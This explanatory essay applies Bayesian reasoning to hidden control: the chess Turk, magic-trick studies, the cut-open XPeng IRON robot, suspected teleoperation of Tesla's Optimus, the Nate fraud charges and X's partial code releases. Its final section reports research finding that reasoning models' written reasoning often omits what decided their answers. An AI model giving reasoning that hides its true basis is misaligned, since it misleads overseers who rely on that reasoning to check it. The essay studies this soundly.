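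After the magnet tests, outside control is very improbable. The result was equally likely with a hidden player or pure mechanism (0.95 for each), so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Both explanations have therefore become more probable by the same factor, and a hidden player is still two and a half times as probable as pure mechanism.

The magnet tests did little to distinguish a hidden player from a genuine chess machine. The hidden player relied on magnets to follow the game, but a genuine machine would also have needed some way to detect its opponent's moves, and magnets in the chessmen would have been a sensible choice. Even the version of the test that threatened the Turk's play, with a loadstone in the middle of the board, might have confused a genuine machine as badly as it confused a man. A spectator who discovered the magnets would therefore have learned how the Turk sensed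 the moves, but very little about whether a person or a machine was choosing its replies.

Now take the same spectator after Maelzel has opened the doors. He is convinced that nobody is inside, so he sets the hidden player to 0. The remaining two explanations keep their proportions, which makes them 0.4 for mechanism and 0.6 for magnetic control. Then the loadstone goes on the box and the Turk plays on:

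P(mechanism | undisturbed play) = (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95) = 0.38 / 0.41 ≈ 0.93

The doors alone raised his belief in pure mechanism from 0.2 to 0.4, and the magnet alone would have raised it to 0.28. Together they raised it to 0.93, because each demonstration ruled out the explanation that the other left open. The order did not matter. The doors seemed to show that no one was inside, the magnet showed that no one was steering the machine magnetically from outside, and he had not thought of any other explanation.

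His reasoning about the magnet was sound. His error came entirely from the doors, but the magnet test made it much more consequential, because a fair test of one explanation added to his confidence in a false one. A more careful test with a stronger loadstone would have made him slightly more confident in the false explanation. The Oxford Graduate, who had also let the doors convince him, avoided this mistake only because he had also listed a wire as a possible explanation.

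Bayes' rule multiplies the existing probability, so once our spectator had given a hidden player a probability of 0, no later evidence could raise it. Suppose the doors had instead left him with a 5 per cent suspicion of a hidden player, and he had split the rest in the same proportions as before. After the magnet test he would have given pure mechanism about 0.83 and the player about 0.11. He would still have favoured the wrong explanation, but later evidence could have changed his mind. Evans quotes Allen on an evening when Maelzel was bringing the Turk out from behind its curtain and a noise between a rattle, a cough and a sneeze came from inside it. Maelzel pushed the machine back. If such a noise is fifty times as likely from a box with a man in it as from a box of clockwork, it would have raised the doubter's odds to more than six to one for a man over pure mechanism, while a spectator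 who had ruled out a player would have had to attribute it to the clockwork.

### False solutions

Conjurors use the term "false solution" for a wrong explanation that the audience is meant to think of. In *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection*, Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues (2014) describe much of magic as feigned action, in which the performer pretends to do one thing while doing another, so that spectators credit the effect to the wrong cause. According to magicians' lore, a false solution keeps people from finding the real method even after the performer has shown that the false solution can't be right. The magnet tests look like a case of this, and psychologists have tested the idea with card tricks.

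Thomas and Didierjean (2016), in *Magicians fix your mind*, used a trick in which the participant freely chose one of six face-down cards and the magician turned out to have predicted it. The secret was that all six cards were the same. Before the trick, some participants heard an unlikely explanation, that the magician could influence their choice with his gestures. They were less likely to find the secret than people who had simply watched, even when the experimenters asked them to suppose that their answer was wrong and look for another. But once the experimenters told them outright that the gesture explanation was false, most of them worked out the secret, contrary to magicians' lore.

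The researchers suspected they had used the wrong sort of false solution. Theirs was implausible, and they had stated it aloud, whereas a magician usually lets people arrive at an obvious one by themselves. *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?*, published by Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn in 2018, describes a second experiment, in which 120 students at Goldsmiths, University of London, watched a live trick. The queen of clubs seemed to travel from the top of a pack to the magician's back pocket, but a second queen of clubs had been in the pocket all along. Each student watched one of three versions, forty to each, and then explained how it was done, with no time limit.

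In one version, the magician clumsily pretended to hide the card in his palm and then reached into his pocket. Of those who saw it, 82.5 per cent said he had palmed the card and only 12.5 per cent mentioned a duplicate. In another, he showed an empty hand before reaching into his pocket, and 87.5 per cent found the secret. In the third, he pretended to palm the card, then stopped and turned his hand over to show that it was empty. Only 60 per cent found the secret, although just one student in the group still believed he had palmed the card. A quarter of the group said they didn't know.

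The difference between 87.5 and 60 per cent, or 35 students against 24, is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Thomas and colleagues suggest that the students gave up the idea that the card was palmed but kept an assumption that had come with it, that there was only one queen of clubs and it had to move somehow. This explanation fits the answers but remains a hypothesis, because the experiment recorded what people concluded and not how they reached their conclusions.

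Poe reasoned about the magnet in the same way. He disproved one use of magnets, steering the machine from outside, and then stopped considering them at all. The hidden player still had to follow the game somehow, so Poe decided that the man must be looking at the board. He seems to have kept assuming that a magnet could matter only by moving the arm. There may be a simpler explanation, though. Most people play chess by looking at the board, and Poe might have put the man's head in the Turk's chest even if nobody had ever mentioned magnets.

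The experiments are less help in explaining the larger mistake, the belief that nobody was inside, because people could make it without fixating on magnets. The performer in the card trick did nothing to rule out a duplicate queen. But people who saw the Turk thought of the right answer straight away, as Windisch did when he suspected a hidden child, and gave it up because the open doors appeared to refute it.

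There are also reasons not to rely heavily on the card-trick results. The performer in the 2018 experiment was its first author, who knew what each version was supposed to show. Even so, 60 per cent of the students saw through the trick. Université de Franche-Comté's *Cyril THOMAS* lists Thomas's publications up to 2026 and includes no repeat of either experiment. In *Magic and cognition*, De Lucas and Duñabeitia (2026) found 55 empirical studies in the whole field, 22 of them from the United Kingdom, and thought they were too varied and too concentrated in a few countries to support broad conclusions.

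Showmen may not have known how their tricks affected people's minds, either. *Expertise in magicians* (Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole, 2025) describes a study of a technique for making a spectator take a particular card. Magicians rated the delay between the crucial movement and the choice as the most important factor in the technique's success, but when researchers measured its effect, the delay made no difference. Kempelen may have invited magnet tests to suggest a false solution, or just because he was tired of hearing about magnets.

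A related experiment bears on the Turk's clumsiness. Pailhès, Lee and Kuhn (2022), in *Too perfect to be good?*, showed 338 people a video of a magician who seemed to read a volunteer's mind and name the card she was thinking of. The volunteer was a stooge. In some versions the magician got everything right, and in others he named a six instead of a nine. The correct explanation, that the performance was staged, made up only about 9 per cent of those people gave, but it was more common after the flawless versions. The small mistake made viewers less suspicious, though they also enjoyed the trick less.

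According to Poe, when a chessman stood slightly out of place, the Turk's hand closed on nothing, moved to the destination as if it held the piece, and returned to its cushion, leaving Maelzel to finish the move. A man working the arm from under the board would have made the same mistake because he couldn't see whether the fingers had caught anything, though a spectator could easily think that only a machine would make it.

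### The casket and the shuffling feet

Kempelen's little casket, which he looked into during games, was a second false lead. It resembled the magician's pretended palming more closely than the magnet tests did, because Kempelen left people to guess what it was for and never publicly ruled it out. It was a less successful lure than the palming, though, if Windisch was right that most people took it for a distraction. It may have worked on them anyway, because someone who has decided that the casket is a decoy is still thinking about the exhibitor's side table instead of the cabinet, where the answer is.

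Kempelen's audiences could not check his claim that the Turk needed the casket, because they could not remove it and see what happened. Maelzel in effect tested the claim later, when he exhibited the Turk without the casket. The Turk kept winning, so either the casket had never mattered or Maelzel had found a replacement for it.

Some of Maelzel's habits had a similar effect. Poe noticed that when the Turk hesitated over a move, Maelzel sometimes stood close to its right side and laid a hand carelessly on the box. He also had an odd shuffle of the feet, which Poe thought likely to arouse suspicion in people "more cunning than sagacious". Poe supposed that these were either mannerisms or deliberate attempts to encourage a false belief that the Turk was purely mechanical. He didn't explain how suspicious behaviour could encourage that belief, but the magnet example suggests an answer. A spectator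 who suspected the feet could watch them, see that the arm also moved when Maelzel was standing still on the other side of the room, and rule him out. If the spectator had already ruled out a man in the box, clockwork would be the only explanation he had left.

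## A robot cut open on stage: XPeng's IRON in November 2025

In November 2025, people who had watched a new humanoid robot from XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, decided that it was a woman in a suit, the reverse of the mistake Maelzel's audiences made when they took a hidden man for a machine. XPeng responded by cutting the robot's leg open in front of an audience and having the robot walk away. This was a better demonstration than any Kempelen or Maelzel gave. It showed that no ordinary performer was inside, but a person could still have been controlling the robot remotely.

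### From the catwalk to the scissors

XPeng's IRON robot walked down a stage in Guangzhou on 5 November 2025. It had synthetic skin over its whole body, a flexible spine and 82 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move). He Xiaopeng, the company's chairman and chief executive, credited its light stride to extra passive joints at the toes, according to the trade site EVMagz.

City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* recounts that many people on Weibo insisted IRON was a real woman in disguise, and that the claim became one of the site's top trending topics. XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, first answered with arguments. The newsletter The Uncanny Squad lists three: anyone standing close could hear a cooling fan, the dents that looked like ears held microphones, and the hands were too small to fit a person's hands inside. The next morning he released a video in which,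 according to KMJournal, he unzips IRON's back to show the machinery.

The video did not end the argument. He later complained, in remarks that Huanqiu's *人形机器人IRON动作过于逼真引质疑* reports, that people doubted even footage shot in a single take. So on the evening of Thursday 6 November XPeng brought IRON back on stage, switched it on and cut through the covering of one leg with scissors, exposing the metal frame and wiring. He said the company had decided to do this only an hour earlier and had never before cut the robot's skin with the power on. IRON then walked the stage again, as New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* describes, and He told the audience that he believed no more proof was needed. (Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* puts the cut in the middle of the 5 November presentation, but XPeng was answering doubts that the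 presentation had raised, so the later date makes more sense.)

XPeng's shares rose nearly 9 per cent in Hong Kong that Thursday. The cutting can't have caused the rise, because it took place in the evening and regular trading there ends at 4 p.m. City News Service links the rise to the morning's video, but XPeng had announced a robotaxi fleet, a new AI model and two flying vehicles the day before, so it is hard to say how much was due to the robot. One New Atlas reader thought the whole affair was a publicity stunt. Whether or not XPeng planned the argument, it benefited from it, as Maelzel had from the argument over the Turk.

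By 11 November the company had released another video of IRON dancing and then being stripped to a metal skeleton. Notebookcheck's *XPeng strips down humanoid robot Iron to reveal its high-tech inner workings* describes the actuators, servos and wiring underneath.

### What each step ruled out

He Xiaopeng's first arguments were weaker than they sounded. Performers in heavy costumes sometimes wear cooling fans, so a whirring noise is not much more likely to come from a robot than from a person in a suit. Anyone can sew microphones into a hood. The small hands were better evidence, since an adult's hand can't fit into a narrower glove, but only someone close enough to measure the hands could have checked.

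The unzipped back was harder to explain away, because a performer's ribs and spine would have had to be where the machinery was. But this argument depends on how deep the machinery went. The Turk's drawer looked as deep as the chest but was shallower, and a New Atlas reader suggested that the robot was a woman wearing a back plate with flashing lights. Viewers also had to trust that the robot in the film was the figure they had seen on stage, since filming in a single take prevents a switch partway through but not one before the camera starts.

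The live cut largely dealt with both problems. A slim leg full of metal is a much worse hiding place than the Turk's cabinet, because it has no room for a human shin. XPeng also had the same figure walk afterwards, so the audience saw the exposed leg carry the robot's weight, whereas Willis had complained that Maelzel never showed the Turk's machinery moving. If XPeng had shown a motionless metal leg and then dropped a curtain, a sceptic could have supposed that a dummy had briefly taken the performer's place. IRON passed a test in the strict sense, because the scissors would have reached skin if an ordinary performer had been in the suit.

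According to Dao Insights, some sceptics quickly responded to the cut by claiming that the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg. XPeng had opened only one leg, and a powered artificial leg also contains metal joints, motors and wires. The audience would have seen much the same thing in either case, so the cut is almost no evidence against this claim.

The theory that a performer with an artificial leg was inside is still a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that before the cut a viewer gave a probability of 0.6 to a robot, 0.399 to an ordinary performer and 0.001 to a performer with an artificial leg. The cut all but rules out the ordinary performer and leaves the other two in the same proportion, 600 to 1, so the probability of an artificial leg rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 600. The theory's supporters also needed a new assumption for each new fact. One New Atlas reader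 explained the narrow hands by proposing that the woman had lost both of hers. The loadstone test couldn't rule out a hidden player in the Turk either, but a hidden player had been a likely explanation from the start.

XPeng could have disproved the theory that a performer was inside by letting a sceptic choose where to cut. Two New Atlas readers wanted the head uncovered. The teardown video showed more than the cut with scissors had, because it exposed the rest of the body, but it was another film made by the company. Anyone who rejected it had to believe that XPeng could build a convincing robot skeleton and had hired a performer anyway.

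### Who or what controlled the walk

Seeing a machine move does not show what is driving it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the founder of the vehicle maker Nikola misled investors with a video in which a prototype seemed to drive down a road but was rolling down a slope. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) recounts the case in a survey of technology frauds.

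IRON's motors clearly moved its legs, but the commands to those motors could have come from several sources. Software on board could have worked out each step as the robot walked, or replayed a prepared walk with small corrections for balance. A person off stage could also have sent commands by radio, using a handset or a motion-capture suit whose movements the robot copied. The leg would contain the same metal in every case and could move in the same way, so seeing inside one leg or both gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between any two of these explanations.

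Huanqiu reports that He Xiaopeng said only machinery and AI drive the robot, with nobody hidden inside. At the launch, XPeng described several AI systems working together for dialogue, interaction and movement (TechNode, 2025). Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* adds that the robot can respond physically to what its cameras pick up without first turning it into language. But a robot does not need to see or talk to cross an empty stage, so these abilities may have played no part in the walk.

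The company was more specific about the dance in the teardown video. Engineers gave an AI model recordings of human dancers, and He said that IRON learned the routine in two hours. The same job had taken two weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. This explains how IRON learned the dance, but it does not show that the robot could have danced anything other than that routine. None of these explanations covers whether someone off stage started the walk, steered it or stood ready to take over.

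None of that would necessarily have been dishonest. People don't expect a fashion model to improvise on a catwalk, and a staff member with a stop button is a sensible precaution near a heavy machine. He Xiaopeng's statement that machinery and AI alone drove IRON would be false if a person had steered it down the stage, but roughly true if someone had only pressed "start".

Switching off every radio link would test for a remote operator, but the robot may still be replaying recorded movements. An obstacle placed in its path by a stranger, without warning, would test for that. XPeng would have to run both tests at once, because if the radio were on, an operator watching through the robot's cameras could steer it round the obstacle. If the tests came one after the other, the exhibitor could change methods in between, much as the Turk's hidden player moved from one cupboard to the other while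 Maelzel opened and closed the doors in turn.

At the end of January 2026, IRON fell over during its first appearance at a shopping mall, in Shenzhen. XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, likened the fall to children learning to walk. TechNode (2026) reports that an XPeng vice president said it had eased suspicion that a human performer was operating the robot. Stuff (2026) agreed that people could now be much more certain that there was machinery inside.

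The fall was weak evidence for either conclusion. People in costumes fall over too, and a robot under remote control can fall as easily as one that controls itself. A person who trips usually throws out their hands, so how IRON fell would be better evidence than the fall itself. The vice president may have been right about the public's reaction, though, since a small mistake also made viewers less suspicious of the mind-reading magician. The fall is more relevant to XPeng's business plans. The company aimed to mass-produce humanoid robots by the end of 2026 and to put IRON to work as a tour guide and sales clerk, where it would have to stay upright in places like that mall.

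### Tesla's Optimus and an operator at a distance

Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus, by contrast, raised suspicions of human control when it fell over while handing out water bottles at an event in Miami in early December 2025. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a video in which the robot knocks some bottles off a desk, moves both hands up towards its head and falls over backwards. Some viewers thought it looked like someone taking off a virtual-reality headset. They suspected that a remote operator had done just that while Optimus was still copying every movement. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

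Cutting Optimus open would have been useless here, because the suspected operator was not inside it. The evidence was the robot's gesture, which matched the movement an operator makes when taking off a headset. A robot working by itself has no headset to remove, but its software may also throw its arms up while trying to recover its balance. Tesla has also trained its robots with workers who wore motion-capture suits and headsets, so a network that learned from those sessions could conceivably reproduce the movement of taking a headset off, although engineers would have good reason to trim that part from the recordings.

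Tesla's record makes a remote operator more plausible. At its robotaxi event in 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. People were apparently controlling some of them remotely. Tesla did not advertise this, though a voice from at least one robot said, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." An operator is probably the best explanation of what happened in Miami, but one short video can't establish it.

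Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has denied remote control on other occasions. He wrote in October 2025 that a robot practising martial arts was "AI, not tele-operated", and told investors that nobody was controlling the one that sparred with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere. Even if both denials are true, they are weak evidence about Miami, because a company can run the same robot with software one day and with a headset the next. Judging the Miami robot by those other demonstrations would be similar to Robert Gilmor's mistake of judging the Turk by Maelzel's mechanical trumpeter.

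Tesla called the Miami event "Autonomy Visualized". The name may have referred only to the cars, since the event also promoted Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Anyone who thought it included the robots would have felt cheated to learn that one had an operator, much as George Walker objected to the word "automaton" on the Turk's posters. A record of the commands that reached the robot before it fell, and where they came from, would be far better evidence of whether a person was controlling it than the name or the gesture.

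### Nate's hidden workers

Internal records of this sort are central to an American criminal case over the shopping app Nate. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities and wire fraud, alleging that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on shopping websites without human help. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, which summarises the indictment, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre secretly made purchases by hand, and the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

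An investor could test the app by ordering a pair of shoes, but the shoes would arrive whether software or a contractor had filled in the checkout form. Slow service might have given the contractors away. White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* recounts the indictment's allegation that Saniger guarded against this by telling them to handle potential investors' test orders first. If so, he knew which orders were tests and could prepare for them, as Maelzel could prepare the cupboards before opening them. Saniger also allegedly told the contractors to remove any mention of Nate from their social media.

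*Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) reports that a natural disaster in the Philippines created a backlog of purchases, and that Nate then set up another call centre in Romania. The disaster was in effect an accidental intervention that the founder could not prepare for. It disrupted the contractors' work, and the resulting backlog should not have happened if software was completing nearly all the purchases. But customers who did not already know where the contractors were would have noticed only that their orders were late.

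Nate also had an internal dashboard that displayed its automation rate. This showed how often the app worked without a person, which no single demonstration could show. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and told employees to keep the rate secret, calling the data a trade secret. Nate's pitch materials promised purchases "without human intervention", but prosecutors say that when prospective investors looked into the company, he made an exception for certain "edge cases" in which the AI failed. Quinn Emanuel's survey says that he allegedly made the same exception after a news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. Because that account allowed for some human work, an order done by hand would not contradict it, but an automation rate near zero would.

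By June 2026, no court had ruled on the allegations. The criminal case and a parallel SEC civil case were both at an early stage. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, with a status conference set for 5 November. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls it the first case about AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of a settlement. At trial, Saniger's lawyers could challenge the automation figures, which prosecutors allege he kept from investors and most of his staff.

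## Published code: the ranking algorithm of X

X has been far more open than Nate, whose founder, prosecutors say, hid the one number that would have shown investors who was really making the purchases. The social network, which was called Twitter when Elon Musk bought it in 2022, published its ranking code in 2023 and the code for a rebuilt system in 2026. The code appears to be genuine, but X has never released the trained model that runs the live feed. For almost seven months of 2026 it also withheld the numbers that set how much a reply counts compared with a like, so people who read the code could learn how X calculates a ranking but not which things count most in it.

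### How X builds a feed

X's "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from strangers. The notes that X (2026) published with its code in May describe a process with three main steps.

The system first gathers candidate posts. A program called Thunder collects recent posts from the accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches posts from other accounts. Phoenix turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

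Next, it scores them. A neural network adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, takes in what the user has liked, replied to and shared. For each candidate, it estimates the probability of fifteen actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or blocking its author. The system then combines these estimates:

score = Σ (weight × P(action))

The Σ means that the algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to annoy the user ranks lower.

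Before scoring posts, the algorithm removes duplicates, old posts and posts from muted accounts. After scoring, it lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts by score, takes the top posts and checks them for spam and violence. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, the system selects 50 posts but shows only 35, so that the last check can remove some without leaving gaps in the feed.

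The scoring weights in the formula are separate from the neural network's weights. People at X choose the scoring weights, which are few enough to fit on a page. The code contains the instructions for using both sets of weights. The data are the users' histories, the posts, and the examples used to train the network.

X claims in its notes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and relies mainly on the network. This may be true of the predictions, but people at X still decide how much each one counts in the ranking.

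### Same code, opposite order

Suppose the network scores two posts for one user. It gives a cousin's wedding photo a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. It gives a stranger's sneer about the user's home town a 0.02 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply. These probabilities and the second set of weights in the table are invented. The first set is real. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports that the 2023 code weighted a like at 0.5 and a reply at 13.5.

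| Scoring weights | Wedding photo | Stranger's sneer | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 0.5, reply 13.5 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.685 | The sneer |
| Like 0.5, reply 1 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.06 | The photo |

If a like has a weight of 0.5, the order of the two posts reverses when the weight of a reply exceeds 2.25. Someone who has the formula but not the reply weight can't tell which post ranks first. Reading the formula therefore doesn't help distinguish a system that promotes sneers from one that promotes wedding photos (the likelihood ratio is 1).

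Even if X published the scoring weights, readers could not work out the ranking from them and the code, because it also depends on the network's predictions. If X kept the 2023 weights but retrained the network, it might give the sneer only a 0.01 chance of a reply. The sneer's score would then fall to 0.145 and the photo would rank first again, although the code and scoring weights would be unchanged.

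### What X released, and when

Twitter published the first version of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Musk's demanding "acid test" for the release was whether independent outsiders could determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users" (reprinted in Gorilla Sun's *Everything we learned about the Twitter algorithm so far*). He also promised that within weeks the company would publish "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet", according to DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up*.

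Nobody could have run a decisive test on what Twitter released, because too much was missing. *awesome-twitter-algo* (igorbrigadir) lists most of the code as present but the data, parameters and configurations as missing, along with the safety and advertising components. Twitter said it was withholding the training data and the trained model to protect users' safety and privacy. Critics quoted in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) thought the missing data made the release dishonest. According to Social Media Today, Twitter also didn't deliver the updates it had promised.

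Musk tried again on 10 January 2026, promising to publish within seven days "all code" that determines which ordinary posts and advertisements X recommends, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes for developers. X released the code for its new Grok-based system ten days later. The release omitted the scoring weights, an important part of the 2023 release, although PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) called it complete. X had removed them "for security reasons", Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, told Engadget that he had the code but not "the model that you need to run the algorithm".

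The first major update came on 15 May, after sixteen weeks instead of four, and the next on 13 August. The May version included a trained model that people could run at home, though X called it a "mini" model. Running it shows that the published parts work together, but not how the live model would rank the same posts.

In July, Musk made his largest promise so far: X would publish its entire codebase after checking it for security holes, and would invite third parties to confirm that the live system matched the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that his earlier offers had fallen short.

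The August release was much better than January's, though still incomplete. X published the scoring weights and the code that limits a post's visibility. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, found that copying a link to a post counts forty times as much as liking it. According to *What's missing* (2026), an unsigned guide to the code, X withheld the live model's trained parameters, the prompts for the AI that classifies posts, the advertising auction and the way it assembles a user's history. X had also replaced several severity cut-offs with a dummy value, 9.99.

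| Release | What the company published | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Most of the feed's code, with scoring weights | Trained model, training data, safety and advertising code |
| January 2026 | Code for the new Grok-based system | Scoring weights, trained model, training data |
| May 2026 | A small trained model, code for classifying posts and placing advertisements | Scoring weights, live model |
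| August 2026 | Scoring weights, visibility filters | Live model, classifier prompts, advertising auction, some cut-offs |

### What readers found in the code

The 2023 code contained things that Twitter had not told its users. The company advertised that paying subscribers' replies would get priority, but its subscription page didn't mention a boost for their ordinary tweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* found that the code multiplied the scores of those tweets by two to four. According to the article, this doesn't necessarily mean two to four times as many readers, because the effect on reach, which only Twitter could measure, depends on the user, the tweet and how people react.

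Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist in Hamburg, says in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code openly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts and measurements that favoured Republican over Democratic ones. The second finding is weaker, because code can measure posts by party without promoting them by party. He thinks the 2026 code is less transparent than it looks because the trained model now controls the selection. If that model ranks one party's posts higher, the code will not show it.

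Readers learned smaller facts from the January release, such as that X drops posts more than a day old. Many users claimed to have learned far more. One advised people in a widely read thread to post video, and another told them to stick to one subject. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released.

### What researchers found by measuring the feed

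Researchers don't need the code to find out what the feed promotes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected their data in February 2023, a month before Twitter published any of the code. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants rated both sets in random order.

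The comparison with the newest tweets matters because a feed may be angry simply because the user follows angry accounts. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm selected more emotional tweets, and more tweets hostile to the other political side, than the time-ordered feed did. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. The researchers had expected the algorithm's choices to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. People did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

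*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether X promotes posts that match what its users say they care about. In September and October 2024, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and installed an extension that recorded their feeds. A language model labelled the values in each post. The researchers then correlated each person's ranking of the values with a ranking by how strongly the algorithm promoted each one. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were in the same order, −1 that they were in reverse order, and 0 that they were unrelated.

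The posts available from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the algorithm's choices from those posts ran slightly against their values (−0.15). The second figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found a similar gap between the parties, although the Republican figure was just above zero.

To explain this, the researchers combined their measurements with the published code. Participants tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs, which suggests they were often arguing. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the likes, reposts and replies that the extension recorded, but the 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm with those weights would promote posts that a user was likely to reply to, even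 if the reply was angry.

This explanation had two weak points. The evidence about individual likes and replies came from only 149 people, and the study found correlations without testing what caused them. The researchers also had to assume that a weight published in early 2023 still applied in late 2024, because X had given them no way to check.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, then largely confirmed the mechanism while trying to rebut the study. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reports that he wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that X had known angry replies were causing it. He said X had fixed this in July by multiplying the reply prediction by fifteen for friends' posts. Under the 2023 weights, that change would raise the wedding photo's score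 from 0.235 to 2.125, far above the sneer's 0.685. Bier said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. His account of the cause is credible because it embarrassed X, but checking his figure for the improvement would require a new measurement of the feed.

Unlike the two browser studies, an experiment summarised by Nature Asia (2026) changed what people saw. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic feed or a time-ordered one. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative and activist posts and pushed traditional news outlets down. People assigned to it used X more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people off the algorithm had little effect on their views. Because assignment was random, this is the best evidence that the feed itself changed people's views, but it describes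 the 2023 system, before X rebuilt its ranking around Grok.

### True but incomplete

A disclosure can be false or partial, and the critics who called the 2023 release dishonest conflated the two. In a false disclosure, the exhibitor shows parts that don't do what the audience is told they do, like the Turk's dummy brass. In a partial disclosure, the parts are real but others are missing. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, thought Twitter's code was heavily redacted but saw no sign that it was inauthentic. On that evidence, the disclosure was true but partial.

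A partial disclosure can mislead people, depending on what they believe about the missing part. Maelzel's did when he locked the small cupboard's rear door. X admitted in January that it had removed the scoring weights, so careful readers knew they were missing. Musk's promise of "all code" undercut that admission. The promise could have been literally true, since neither the scoring weights nor a trained model is code in the ordinary sense, but most people who heard it would have expected to learn what X promotes.

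X had some good reasons to hold things back. The training data record what private individuals read and liked, and exact scoring weights help spammers design posts that rank well. X still published such weights in 2023 and again in August 2026, so it can't have thought the danger overwhelming. Musk said that no other social media company publishes its ranking code, and Engadget agrees that X is the only major network to publish parts of it. Without the 2023 release, people would not have known about the subscribers' boost, and Epstein and colleagues would have found their results harder to explain.

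X said the August release would let people answer for themselves "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content". Pensler's *Auf GitHub* describes a tool, released with the code, that lets some users download a file of the labels X has put on their account and posts. Someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts can look for a label that would do this. A file without one rules out labels as the cause, but the live model may still be predicting that nobody will reply to the posts, and users can't inspect that model.

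TikTok took an approach closer to Maelzel's. It announced a transparency centre in Los Angeles in 2020, and later opened others, where it showed invited visitors how it recommends and moderates videos. Kevin Mayer, then its chief executive, said experts would be able to examine the actual code. A company can show a live model on its own premises without handing it to spammers, which X has not managed to do. But the company also picks the visitors, decides what they see, and doesn't let them take a copy.

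Anyone can correct a mistake about X's algorithm by going back to the published code. Engadget wrote that a reply was worth 27 retweets under the 2023 weights, but the weights were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so a reply was worth 27 likes. A visitor who misremembered a number from a screen in Los Angeles could not check it this way, and neither could Windisch when he mistakenly wrote that all the Turk's doors had stood open at once.

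## A language model's written reasoning

X never published the model that ranks its live feed, so nobody outside the company could trace how a user's history led to a post's place on the screen. Companies that sell language models seem to let users trace every answer in this way. A reasoning model is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, and often produces a page or more. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) says such models "show their working". As the title indicates, that working often leaves out what decided the answer.

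The value of a model's written reasoning as evidence depends largely on whether the model could have reached its answer without writing anything down. It also depends on whether training has rewarded or punished what the model writes.

### Why the text looks like an open door

Unlike the Turk's brass machinery, which did nothing, a model's written reasoning often helps produce its answer. A model asked to multiply 17 by 24, for example, might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answer 408. The written steps become part of its input, so by the end it only has to add two numbers already on the page. The reasoning also comes before the answer, so it looks less like an excuse than a later explanation would.

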